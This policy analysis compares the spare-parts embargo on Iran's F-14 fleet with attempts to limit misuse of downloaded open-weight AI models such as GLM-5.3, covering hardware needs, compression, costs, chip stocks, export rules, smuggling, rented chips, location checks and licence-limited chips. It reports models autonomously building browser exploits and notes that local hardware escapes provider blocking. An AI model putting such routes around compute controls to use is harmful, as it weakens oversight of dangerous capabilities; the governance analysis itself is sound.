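Iran ran short of Phoenix missiles for several reasons. By late 1978 it had received 284, ten of them for training, out of a much larger order. It had no supplier for more. In 1984 the CIA reported that many of those left were barely usable after poor storage and maintenance, that they needed a coolant that was in short supply, and that Iranian technicians could not repair the faulty guidance systems. According to Air & Space Magazine, Iran could not use the missile at all in 1986 because it lacked batteries. Nadimi says Iran fired almost its whole stock during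 the war.

When Phoenix missiles became scarce, the air force instead fitted shorter-range American missiles that it already owned, and engineers adapted the Hawk, an American ground-launched missile, to be fired from aircraft. Later efforts to find new weapons for the F-14 had very mixed results, according to TWZ's *Iranian F-14 Tomcats Meet Their Doom In Israeli Airstrikes* (2026).

Withholding parts may thus weaken an aircraft long before grounding it, and counts of flyable aircraft do not show this. Even so, Iran's weakened F-14 fleet shot down at least several dozen Iraqi aircraft. The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats* reports 160 or more claimed kills, 55 of them confirmed, and Trench Art reports about 200 claimed and 64 confirmed.

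Iran's F-14s also deterred Iraqi attacks just by being present. Commanders reserved them for guarding oil terminals and other important sites, and Iraqi formations often turned back when one or two appeared. A pilot who believes that an F-14 can hit him from 100 miles away cannot check whether its radar works. A few aircraft were enough for this purpose, as a few cartridges are enough for a killer. The embargo was better at preventing a long air campaign. The CIA judged in 1984 that Iran could raid tankers and lightly defended targets but could not sustain attacks on Iraq or its Gulf neighbours.

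### The air strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel bombed the F-14s themselves in June 2025, during a 12-day war with Iran. TWZ's *Iranian F-14 'Persian Tomcats' Obliterated In Israeli Airstrike* (2025) describes a video Israel released on 16 June of two being destroyed at Tehran's Mehrabad airport. NDTV's *Israel Destroys Iran's 'Mock-up' F-14 Tomcats Jets* reports that Israel called them operational and Iran called them mock-ups. The Aviationist's *Footage Shows Israeli Air Force Destroying Iranian F-14 Tomcat Jets* (2025) says they were probably real but out of service, based partly on the condition of one tail. Five days later, Israel published footage of strikes on three more F-14s. Satellite images showed that at least two of the five had been standing idle for some time.

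The United States and Israel began a second, much heavier campaign in February 2026. On 8 March Israel said it had attacked F-14s at Isfahan, their main base. TWZ compared satellite images from before and after and found two F-14s destroyed, with a scorch mark where a third had stood. The Space Review gives a total of at least eight, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier image, where only five are in the open. TWZ identifies at least ten other wrecks there as Chinese-made F-7s.

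Cooper told Michigan Public that some of the F-14s targeted in Israel's footage were wooden decoys that had stood in the same place for up to five years. In 1984 the CIA had already noticed that Iran was parking stripped aircraft beside runways, probably to make them look ready to fly. Grounded aircraft can serve as decoys at no extra cost and draw bombs meant for the working ones.

Nobody outside Iran knows whether any of the country's F-14s are left. In April 2026 a US Senate committee approved a bill to let a museum body restore one retired F-14 to flying condition. Jennings (2026), in *US 'Maverick Act' hints at final destruction of Iran's Tomcat fleet*, takes this as a hint that all of Iran's F-14s had been destroyed by then, but the bill is at best an indirect sign. On 10 June, Iranian state media released footage that National Security Journal's *Don't Tell the U.S. Navy* presents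 as an F-14 returning from a combat mission. Monexus (2026) traces copies of the clip to social-media posts that named no base. If the footage is recent, at least one F-14 has survived the embargo and both bombing campaigns.

### Grounded aircraft and unchanged policies

Governments that cut off spare parts usually want a concession from the other side, such as freeing hostages, withdrawing troops or giving up a weapon. An embargo can succeed in grounding aircraft and still fail to win that concession.

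Spare parts gave Washington something to trade with Iran, but withholding them for 47 years did not make Iran friendlier. In October 1980 Carter offered to release military equipment that Iran had already paid for if it freed the embassy hostages. Iran was at war and badly needed the equipment. It released the hostages the following January, but the settlement was mainly about frozen money, and the parts embargo stayed. The secret sales to Iran in 1985 and 1986 led to the release of three hostages in Lebanon, but kidnappers there soon took three more Americans.

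A country denied spare parts can retaliate, as Turkey did in the 1970s. Turkey invaded Cyprus in July 1974 with American weapons, and Congress imposed an arms embargo in February 1975. Most of Turkey's air force depended on American parts, and NATO commanders warned that Turkish forces were deteriorating. Turkey responded by halting American operations at bases on its territory, including posts that monitored Soviet missile tests. Congress eased the embargo within months and repealed it in 1978, although Turkish troops were still in northern Cyprus, where they remain today.

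The embargo on Pakistan limited how the air force used its aircraft but didn't affect the nuclear policy that had provoked it. The United States ended military sales in October 1990, when President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear bomb. Pakistan had received 40 F-16 fighters in the 1980s, and Washington held back 28 more. About 32 of the original 40 were still in the inventory in 2001, but the air force had to ration their flying. Kaiser Tufail, its director of operations during the 1999 fighting with India at Kargil, has written that the air force soon cut back F-16 patrols to save the aircraft for a full-scale war. Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, nearly eight years into the embargo.

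On 9 September 1999 President Bill Clinton cut military ties with Indonesia because militias backed by its army were killing people in East Timor, which had just voted for independence. Three days later Indonesia agreed to admit an international force. That was too soon for its air force to have run out of spare parts, so grounded aircraft can't have been the reason. Indonesia was recovering from a financial crisis and faced a threat to the international loans that kept its government running.

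The aircraft fell into disrepair later, when the United States had less to gain by withholding parts. After the tsunami of December 2004, Indonesia needed its 24 C-130 transports to carry aid to Aceh, but only about seven could fly. Critics of the Indonesian army pointed out that Washington had already been willing to license C-130 parts, so a lack of money was probably part of the reason. The United States released more parts within weeks and lifted the remaining restrictions in November 2005, although Indonesian courts had convicted almost nobody for the killings in East Timor. Indonesia had also received its first four Sukhoi fighters from Russia in 2003, and Washington could not withhold parts for those.

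## How much computing power a downloaded model needs

A downloaded AI model needs a processor, memory to hold its weights, a fast connection between the two, and electricity. None of these is made for one particular model, whereas an F-14 needs thousands of different parts, many of which only the United States could supply. How much the model needs depends on its size and on how many tokens its user wants.

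Developers give a model's size in parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. To produce a token, the processor multiplies each parameter it uses by a number from the calculation so far and adds the result to a running total, which makes roughly two operations per parameter per token. It must first fetch each parameter from memory. When only one person uses the model, fetching takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the memory's bandwidth (how much data it can deliver per second) limits the speed.

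Many large models save work by using only some of their parameters for each token. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes how GLM-5.3 does this. Each token passes through 78 layers of calculation, 75 of which each contain 257 blocks of parameters called experts. In each of those 75 layers, one expert processes every token, and a small calculation selects eight of the other 256, which may differ from one token to the next. The model uses only about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters to produce each token.

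All the experts still have to be in memory, because any of them may be needed next. GLM-5.3 therefore takes up as much memory as a model with 744 billion parameters, but it can run about as fast as one with 40 billion.

### GLM-5.3 on a desktop computer

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 at 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, so the files should take up about 744 GB. They take up 756 GB on Hugging Face, mainly because they hold 753 billion parameters by SemiAnalysis' count. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, says in its guide *How to Run GLM-5.2 Locally with Unsloth* that the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, which has the same size and design as GLM-5.3, needs eight Nvidia H200 chips. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, price an H200 at about $32,000, so eight cost about $256,000, not including the server.

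Quantisation makes the model small enough for a desktop computer. The smallest version from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, takes up 217 GB and fits on a Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory. Unsloth calls it a 1-bit version, but it averages about 2.3 bits per parameter.

The Mac's memory delivers about 800 GB a second, which sets a ceiling on its speed:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

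For GLM-5.3, the processor reads 40 billion × 0.29 bytes, or about 12 GB, for each token. This limits the Mac to about 70 tokens a second, or 6 million a day. The Mac can easily perform the 80 billion operations needed for each token.

Real speeds are lower. Unsloth got about 21.6 tokens a second from its 1-bit version of GLM-5.2 on such a Mac, less than a third of the ceiling. One likely reason is that some layers are compressed less than others. Unsloth explains in its guide to GLM-5, an earlier model of the same size, that it keeps important layers at 8 or 16 bits. Based on the published dimensions, experts account for about 25 billion of the 40 billion active parameters. If Unsloth stores the other 15 billion at 8 bits, the Mac has to read about 22 GB per token, and the ceiling falls to about 36 tokens a second.

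People have also run GLM-5.2 on computers much less suited to it. In *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5*, SlavikF used a workstation with a gaming graphics card and kept most of the model in slower, ordinary memory. In *I tried to run GLM-5.2 on a 64GB Mac*, Borio (2026) used a machine that could hold only about a quarter of the compressed file at a time.

| Computer | Tokens per second | Tokens per day | Tested by |
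|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, 256 GB | 21.6 | 1.9 million | Unsloth |
| Workstation, gaming card and 384 GB | 4.2 | 360,000 | SlavikF |
| Mac, 64 GB | about 2 | 170,000 | Borio |

On Z.ai's own coding test, GLM-5.3 wrote about 75,000 tokens per task at its highest effort setting. The 256 GB Mac could write that many in about an hour, while the workstation would take five. SlavikF's workstation read its instructions at only 15 tokens a second, so it would need almost two hours to read 100,000 tokens of program code before it wrote anything.

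If the Mac draws 300 watts, it uses about 7 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, which costs a dollar or two in most places. A household socket can supply that much power, and the extra use would not stand out on a bill.

### The quality lost to compression

Unsloth checks how often each compressed version's most likely next token matches the original model's. The match rate is 72.6% for the 217 GB version, 78.5% for a 239 GB version that also fits on the 256 GB Mac, and 94.3% for a 467 GB version.

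A different token may work just as well, as when a model writes "large" instead of "big". But one wrong character can break a program, and an agent that works for hours has many chances to make a mistake. Unsloth demonstrated its smallest version by having it write a Snake game, which is much easier than turning a browser bug into a working attack. GLM-5.3's scores on security tests may therefore overstate what a heavily compressed copy can do.

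More memory avoids most of the loss in quality. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*, notes that a 512 GB Mac Studio, which costs a little over €10,000, can just about load the 467 GB version. This is the cheapest way to run GLM-5.3 at close to full quality, but it would be slow, generating at most about 32 tokens a second.

### Buying a computer or renting one

The hosting company Featherless charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3 and $1.40 per million input tokens, or $0.26 if its servers have recently processed the same input. At the output price, everything the 256 GB Mac can generate in a day is worth about $8. If the computer cost $10,000, it would have to run continuously for more than three years to generate $10,000 worth of output.

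An agent's bill depends more on input than on output, because the agent resends the model's instructions and the task history at every step. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, averaging 27,000 tokens of input and 400 of output per step. The output costs about 35 cents. The 5.4 million tokens of input cost $1.40 at the cheapest rate and $7.56 at the full rate.

Cornelißen points out that an attacker who can afford the hardware could have bought access to a commercial model for $20. The advantage of owning the hardware is that no provider can block the attacker.

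### Serving thousands of agents

A company that serves many customers can produce tokens far more cheaply than someone with one machine. Its servers fetch a block of parameters once and use it on tokens from many conversations before fetching the next, a practice called batching. Each conversation also needs memory for a cache of intermediate results, so the server doesn't have to reprocess the whole history at each step. Agents have long histories, so their caches are large.

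*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that the usual way of analysing chip performance overlooks memory capacity, which can limit agents even when the processor and its memory connection are partly idle. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* compares two servers running a 405-billion-parameter model in late 2024. The one with AMD chips produced about 1,970 tokens a second, while the one with Nvidia H100 chips produced 643 because it had no memory left for batching. A chip's arithmetic speed, which export rules have often relied on, is therefore a poor guide to how many agents it can serve.

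Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, replayed recorded coding sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. In one test, eight Nvidia B300 chips handled 384 sessions at once. At that rate, 10,000 agents would need about 210 chips.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) used the same model but measured how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at a guaranteed speed. Nvidia's GB300 system served 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each, roughly 20 times as many as the older H200, according to Forkast. Ten thousand agents would therefore need about 110 kilowatts on the GB300 system, or roughly 80 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, and over 2 megawatts on H200s. These figures leave out cooling and networking.

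Differences in input length probably explain part of the gap between 80 and 210 chips. The typical request in the AgentX test had 88,000 tokens of input, compared with an average of about 27,000 in the other test. At $50,000 each, the chips would cost between $4 million and $11 million, while ten thousand Macs running GLM-5.3 at a similar speed would cost $100 million at $10,000 each. Anyone who wants thousands of capable agents at once therefore has a strong reason to use a data centre.

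### Ord's argument about who pays

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues that a shift towards heavier use of inference makes open weights matter less. If a developer improves a model by training it more, the developer pays once and everyone who downloads the weights benefits for free. If the model instead does better by working longer on each task, its users pay for the extra computing every time.

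When better performance takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Users can still download the weights for free, but they have to pay for the computing to run them. Ord concluded that open-weight models could become much less valuable to their users and less dangerous. The same goes for stolen weights, because a thief must also pay for the computing to run a model at scale.

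In October 2025 Ord softened the claim in a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), writing that heavier inference would "somewhat" reduce the risks of open weights, with an exception. A person seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon needs very good answers to only a few questions, and can afford a lot of inference on each. If extra inference improves the answers, more models become good enough for that purpose. The cost of inference therefore protects against mass use, but extra inference may make a single dangerous task easier.

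Ord's argument depends on better performance coming mainly from inference, which is only partly true of GLM-5.3. When testers gave it six hours instead of two on the timed attack-building tasks, it finished only 24% more of them. Extra training helped far more, as GLM-5.3 finished more than three times as many tasks in two hours as GLM-5.2, which uses the same underlying model. On Z.ai's private coding test, GLM-5.3 scored 31.4% with about 50,000 output tokens per task, while GLM-5.2 scored 23.4% with 96,000. Z.ai paid for the extra training, and anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets the benefit free. One model isn't enough to settle the general question, but GLM-5.3 is more dangerous than GLM-5.2 and costs no more to run.

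Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that new abilities often need a lot of inference at first but doubts that they stay expensive. In its example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and another used about 5 million to reach that score in December. The later model had a higher price per token, so the cost fell only by a factor of about three in those eight months.

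Other estimates of the fall are steeper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) put the fall at about 13-fold. At that rate, a task that needs $1,000 of inference today would cost $77 in a year and $6 in two. The protection Ord describes would then last a year or two for any particular ability, although the newest abilities may always be expensive.

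Benchmarks probably exaggerate the trend. Some of the models that need the least computing power are distilled, meaning that a developer trained a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also expects that models below some size cannot have strong general abilities as agents, however well developers train them.

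### Old copies and new models

The price of reaching a given benchmark score can fall without the same fall in the price of running a particular model file. A person who downloaded GLM-5.3 in August 2026 will still have a model with 744 billion parameters in 2028.

That copy does become easier to run. Better software can speed it up. Unsloth, for example, made the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash up to 3.3 times faster about a week after its release. Hardware improves too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But an old copy still needs room for its parameters, and GLM-5.3 already loses noticeable quality when shrunk to 217 GB.

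Larger savings come from replacing the model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms alone make open models about three times more efficient each year. Someone with an old copy can benefit from any part of this gain that comes from better software for running models, but needs new weights to get the part that comes from better training.

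GLM-5.3-Flash shows how quickly that can happen. It came out in late August 2026, ten weeks after GLM-5.2, and is a newly trained model with 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active. According to Unsloth, it outperforms GLM-5.2 and runs in 102 GB of memory, less than half of what the smallest version of GLM-5.2 needs. Morishige (2026), in *I tested the practical boundary by running 320B GLM-5.3-Flash*, calculated that each of three compressed versions would physically fit on a single DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer with 128 GB of memory.

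Smaller models can run even on gaming computers. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models that run on one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 with about 33 billion parameters scored 62% on a graduate-level science test in January 2025. Three months earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest closed models, had scored 60%.

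The delay may be longer for agents. Epoch AI acknowledges that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, and its comparison ends in August 2025. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicts that a new model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on one gaming card with 32 GB of memory by late 2027. He calls this estimate conservative. CAISI likened GLM-5.2 to an American model from February 2026, so his date implies a delay of over a year and a half.

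The largest open models are getting bigger. Kimi K3, from Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and does not fit on one server of B200 chips, according to Quilici and colleagues. If Unsloth compressed it as heavily as its smallest version of GLM-5.3, it would still take up about 800 GB, too much for a 512 GB Mac. The newest abilities may therefore keep appearing first in models that only data centres can run well, then reach desktop computers in smaller models months or years later.

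A government could slow the use of GLM-5.3 by limiting the supply of large-memory computers. The limit would become less effective whenever a developer released a smaller model that could do the same things.

### Harms that need one machine and harms that need many

A single machine is enough when the harm depends on one good result, such as a working exploit for breaking into one company. In Anthropic's session, GLM-5.3-Flash took eight hours of computing to turn a known Chrome bug into a chain of exploits. A hosted model writing 60 tokens a second would produce about 1.7 million tokens in that time. Not counting the time to read the input, the 256 GB Mac could write that many in 22 hours and SlavikF's workstation in just under five days. The delay would matter to an attacker racing to exploit a bug before a company fixes it, but not to one with a bug nobody else knows about.

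Help with a chemical or biological weapon also takes few tokens, so the computing power needed for inference won't stop a person from building one. Missing materials, missing skills or a model that doesn't know enough still could.

Other harms need many capable agents at once. Z.ai and Chinese security teams used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Searching that many projects would take one Mac about 20 years if each project required 50 million output tokens. An attacker with a few desktop computers also couldn't break into thousands of organisations before they can install a fix, or run thousands of intrusions that each need constant attention.

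Generating text in large volumes does not always require a data centre. Writing scam messages takes far less ability than developing a browser exploit, so a small model on a gaming card can produce them in large numbers. Withholding computing power could most plausibly limit harms that need both a very capable model and a great many tokens. Price would stop few attackers even in those cases, since the 13 billion tokens in the example would cost about $59,000 at Featherless's rate for output, but the attacker would still need a hosting company willing to sell to them.

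## Restricting chips when many have already been sold

Running thousands of capable agents takes data-centre chips. These chips are durable, so a ban on sales would leave owners with the ones they already have.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments might find AI chips easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. Large users are hard to hide because they need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. In 2023 only about 140 data centres in the world drew more than 100 megawatts. Whoever holds a chip can cut off other people's access to it, and a chip that is busy with one person's work can't do someone else's. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Very few companies make the best ones. Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre graphics chips, and most advanced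 chips were manufactured by the Taiwanese company TSMC, which depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

The argument is strongest for training new models. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that controls on computing work less well against small deployments, especially once a model's weights are public. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

### The chips already in use

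Epoch AI's estimates of AI chip sales, based on company accounts and analysts' reports, add up to about 20 million data-centre chips from 2022 to late 2025. Together, these chips have the arithmetic speed of about 18 million Nvidia H100s. Nvidia sold about 9.5 million of them, and Google, Amazon, Huawei and AMD account for the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of the individual estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

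The total is much larger now. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li put the growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold, which would bring it close to 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimated that Broadcom, Google's chip supplier, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in one quarter of 2026.

Even the older chips could run many copies of a downloaded model. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s by late 2025. GLM-5.3 at its published precision fits in the memory of two servers with eight H100s each, so the 4.3 million chips could run about 270,000 copies, each serving many people. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that the newer Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with an open-weight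 model of a trillion parameters, depending on how much input each request contains. Even at the lowest rate, they would need less than half a minute to generate 13 billion tokens, enough to search the 269 software projects in the earlier example for flaws.

The numbers are much less certain outside data centres. Nvidia said in January 2024 that more than 100 million people used its RTX graphics cards, most of which have too little memory for a large model. If 3% of the cards have at least 24 GB, about 3 million do. Apple doesn't publish sales of individual Mac models. Its buyers add 23,000 Mac Studios with at least 256 GB of memory a year if it sells 23 million Macs a year, 1% of them are Mac Studios and 10% of the Mac Studios have that much memory.

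| Hardware | Rough number | What one unit can run |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre AI chips | 20 million sold by late 2025, many more since | A share of the largest open models, for many users at once |
| Gaming cards with at least 24 GB | A few million | A compressed model of about 30 billion parameters |
| Desktop computers with at least 256 GB of fast memory | Probably tens of thousands | One heavily compressed copy of GLM-5.3 |
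| Ordinary servers with at least 256 GB | Millions | The same copy, but much more slowly |

The chips are therefore a legacy stock themselves. Governments know where the biggest clusters are, but nobody has a complete list of who owns the smaller servers, the gaming cards or the Macs. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry, which would be easiest to begin with new sales.

### How long chips last

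Some chips fail in use. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024, it ran 16,384 H100s for 54 days and recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faults in their memory. At that pace, about 9% of the chips would have a fault each year. The share that fails permanently is probably lower, because a restart or repair fixes some faults.

Owners often stop using chips long before they break, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Large technology companies generally spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts. The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that two or three years was more realistic. Google said around the same time that its own seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully in use. Epoch AI says that AI hardware lasts several years but that the exact figure is controversial.

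A complete ban on new chips would settle much of that argument, because owners with nothing better to buy would run their old chips until they failed, and would repair more of them. Reuters reported in July 2025 that one company in Shenzhen was repairing up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month, although the United States had banned their sale to China. A physical failure rate of 10% a year is therefore a reasonable, perhaps slightly high, assumption for a fleet cut off from new supply.

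### Better software on the same chips

Failures reduce the number of working chips, but improvements in serving software can raise the output of each one. If 10% of chips fail each year and software triples the output of the rest each year, capacity after two years is 0.9² × 3², or about 7.3 times the starting level. Without software gains, it is 0.9², or 0.81 times the starting level. A software gain of just over 11% a year is enough to offset the failures.

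| Years after the cut-off | No software gains | Output triples once, in the first year | Output triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.8 | 143 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.05 | about 20,600 |

The last column can't apply to a fixed copy of a model for long, because estimates of a threefold yearly gain include the benefit of switching to newer models. Someone who keeps the same weights on the same chips gains only from better serving software.

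The gain from better software can be very large at first. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100. With basic software that handled one request at a time, the chip produced 24 tokens a second. In batches of 32 requests it produced 654, and with vLLM, a free program for serving models, it produced 13,393. But anyone can download vLLM today, so a competent operator already has this gain when a ban begins.

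Later software gains depend on how new the hardware is. Nvidia says that software updates cut the cost of running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on its then-new Blackwell chips about fivefold in two months. According to StorageReview, Nvidia reported up to 2.7 times the output from DeepSeek-R1 on another new system after six months of updates. The cloud company Lambda got only 9% more output from its B200 chips in six months. Nvidia sells chips and Lambda rents them out, so both have reason to publicise their best results. If Lambda's gain continued, it would come to about 19% a year, more than enough to offset failures of 10%.

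Software improvements can raise the output of existing chips only so far. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs and found that serving software achieved about 65% of the chips' advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth. Perfect software could therefore raise output by a factor of about 1.5 where arithmetic is the bottleneck and 3.3 where memory bandwidth is. Programmers can exceed these limits by reducing the work per token. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Most large providers probably use it already.

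For a fixed model, capacity would most plausibly rise perhaps two- or threefold, mostly in the first year or two, and then decline slowly. If 10% of chips fail each year, a single tripling would keep capacity above its starting level for ten years. A ban on new chips would take too long to reduce the use of GLM-5.3, and long before it did, users could switch to a smaller model that does the same work.

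### American export rules

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to slow Chinese military and AI development. The first rules covered chips with both high arithmetic speed and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, and sold about 240,000 of them, according to Epoch AI, before a second set of rules covered them in October 2023. Those rules also stopped Nvidia from selling its best gaming card, the RTX 4090, to China.

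Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory and higher bandwidth. That made it poor for training but good for running finished models, which is what users of downloaded weights need. Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million H20s by late 2025. The US government required a licence for the chip in April 2025, then began granting licences that August in return for a share of the revenue.

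In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed the policy further by agreeing to consider exports of chips such as the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The rule set a ceiling on memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic speed, required testing in the United States and limited shipments to China to half the number sold to American customers. Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips stayed above the ceiling. The department had already dropped planned national quotas for most other countries in May 2025.

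Chinese companies kept adding computing power under the restrictions. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that they had the equivalent of 244,000 H100s at the start of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing abroad. Huawei alone made about 1.25 million AI chips in those two years. The rules still seem to have left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have had. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

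Export rules can limit what a country's largest companies do, but they hardly affect most people who might misuse a downloaded model. Someone in Ohio or Rotterdam can buy the chips without an export licence.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smugglers have moved chips in large numbers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that the US Department of Justice had broken up by December 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the network smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were likely smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

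A customer can also rent chips without moving them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers there. Someone who only wants to run a downloaded model doesn't need to travel, because the files fit on one drive and take only hours to upload. American export rules mainly cover shipments of chips, and renting a chip over the internet doesn't involve a shipment. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control such rentals.

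### Checking where a chip is

A location check relies on the speed of light. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that replies in *t* milliseconds is at most 100*t* kilometres away.

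If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer without stealing the key.

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. In April 2026, Gomes was still recommending location limits and other checks built into chips as a future policy, and listed old hardware, large-scale operation and civil liberties among the problems to solve.

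A location check would help find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't show who was renting a chip or which model was running on it. A chip in a lawful Malaysian data centre would pass the check whoever was renting it.

### A limit built into the chip

A stronger control would make the chip stop working unless its owner keeps renewing a licence. The manufacturer could build in a protected circuit that holds a licence for, say, 30 days or a set number of operations. The circuit would count down as the chip worked and slow it or shut it off at zero. The owner would then need a new licence signed with the issuer's secret key, and the issuer could refuse to grant one if the chip had moved or the owner had broken the rules.

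If chips needed permission that had to be renewed every month, they would work like a consumable instead of a durable good. A stolen chip would be useless within a month, and owners could not stockpile more permission than the issuer gave them.

Limiting a chip by licence requires a protected key, a counter that the owner can't reset and circuits that stop the chip from running without a licence. Engineers can't add missing circuits to a chip after it leaves the factory. Some recent chips have enough security features for a software update to add part of the system, but an owner who wants to avoid the limit can refuse the update or keep the chip offline, and GLM-5.3 and its serving software would still run without the update.

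Sastry and colleagues also discuss a proposal to physically limit how many chips can work together at high speed. This could hinder training, which joins thousands of chips, but a limit that allowed ordinary eight-chip servers would also allow someone to run GLM-5.3 on one of those servers.

New chips with built-in limits would soon outnumber the old ones. Suppose every chip sold from now on had these limits, total capacity grew 2.5-fold a year from 50 million H100-equivalents, and 10% of the old chips failed each year. After two years, the unrestricted chips would provide only 13% of the world's capacity. But they would still equal about 40 million H100s, roughly twice the world's total capacity at the end of 2025, and that amount matters much more than the share to someone with a downloaded model.

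### The cost to everyone else

Nearly all AI computing is lawful, so a general limit on chips would mostly affect people who have done nothing wrong. Computing already looks scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to serve a fixed model is growing 3.4-fold a year while demand, by rough measures, is growing about tenfold. It expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users to smaller ones.

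Attackers could often afford higher prices for computing. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, working without human input in a sealed test, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If a shortage made computing ten times as expensive, an attack would cost about $10,000, which a criminal gang could easily recover. A student or a small clinic would be more likely to give up if prices rose that much.

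Poorer countries would also be worse off. Gomes cites a finding that only 30 countries have public cloud centres with AI chips, and argues that open-weight models are one of the few ways for the rest to build their own AI systems. He expects restrictions without a lawful alternative to drive users to informal suppliers, where nobody can monitor misuse.

If built-in limits let a company or government switch off chips abroad, it gains power over the hospitals and banks that use them, and so does a hacker who steals its signing key. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 contained tracking and shutdown features. Nvidia denied it and argued that a kill switch would help hackers. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on computing could harm privacy and concentrate power, and want them used only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance.

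### Limits on the largest uses

Restricting new chips makes much more sense against someone who wants enormous capacity. At the rate Quilici and colleagues measured, a million agents working at once would need about 21,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. These would cost about $900 million at Epoch AI's estimate of $43,000 each, and would draw 29 megawatts, or nearly 60 with cooling and other equipment. The smuggling network in the Justice Department case moved less than a third as many chips in eight months, and those chips were older and slower.

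A limit on new supply also makes an existing fleet less important over time. If the rest of the world's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, an owner who can't buy more chips has about a sixth of their former share after two years, even if none of their chips fail. That could help defenders, who could use their growing capacity to find and fix software flaws faster than that owner can exploit them. This advantage depends on defenders getting the new chips and using them this way, and it does little for a company if an attacker finds a flaw in its software first.

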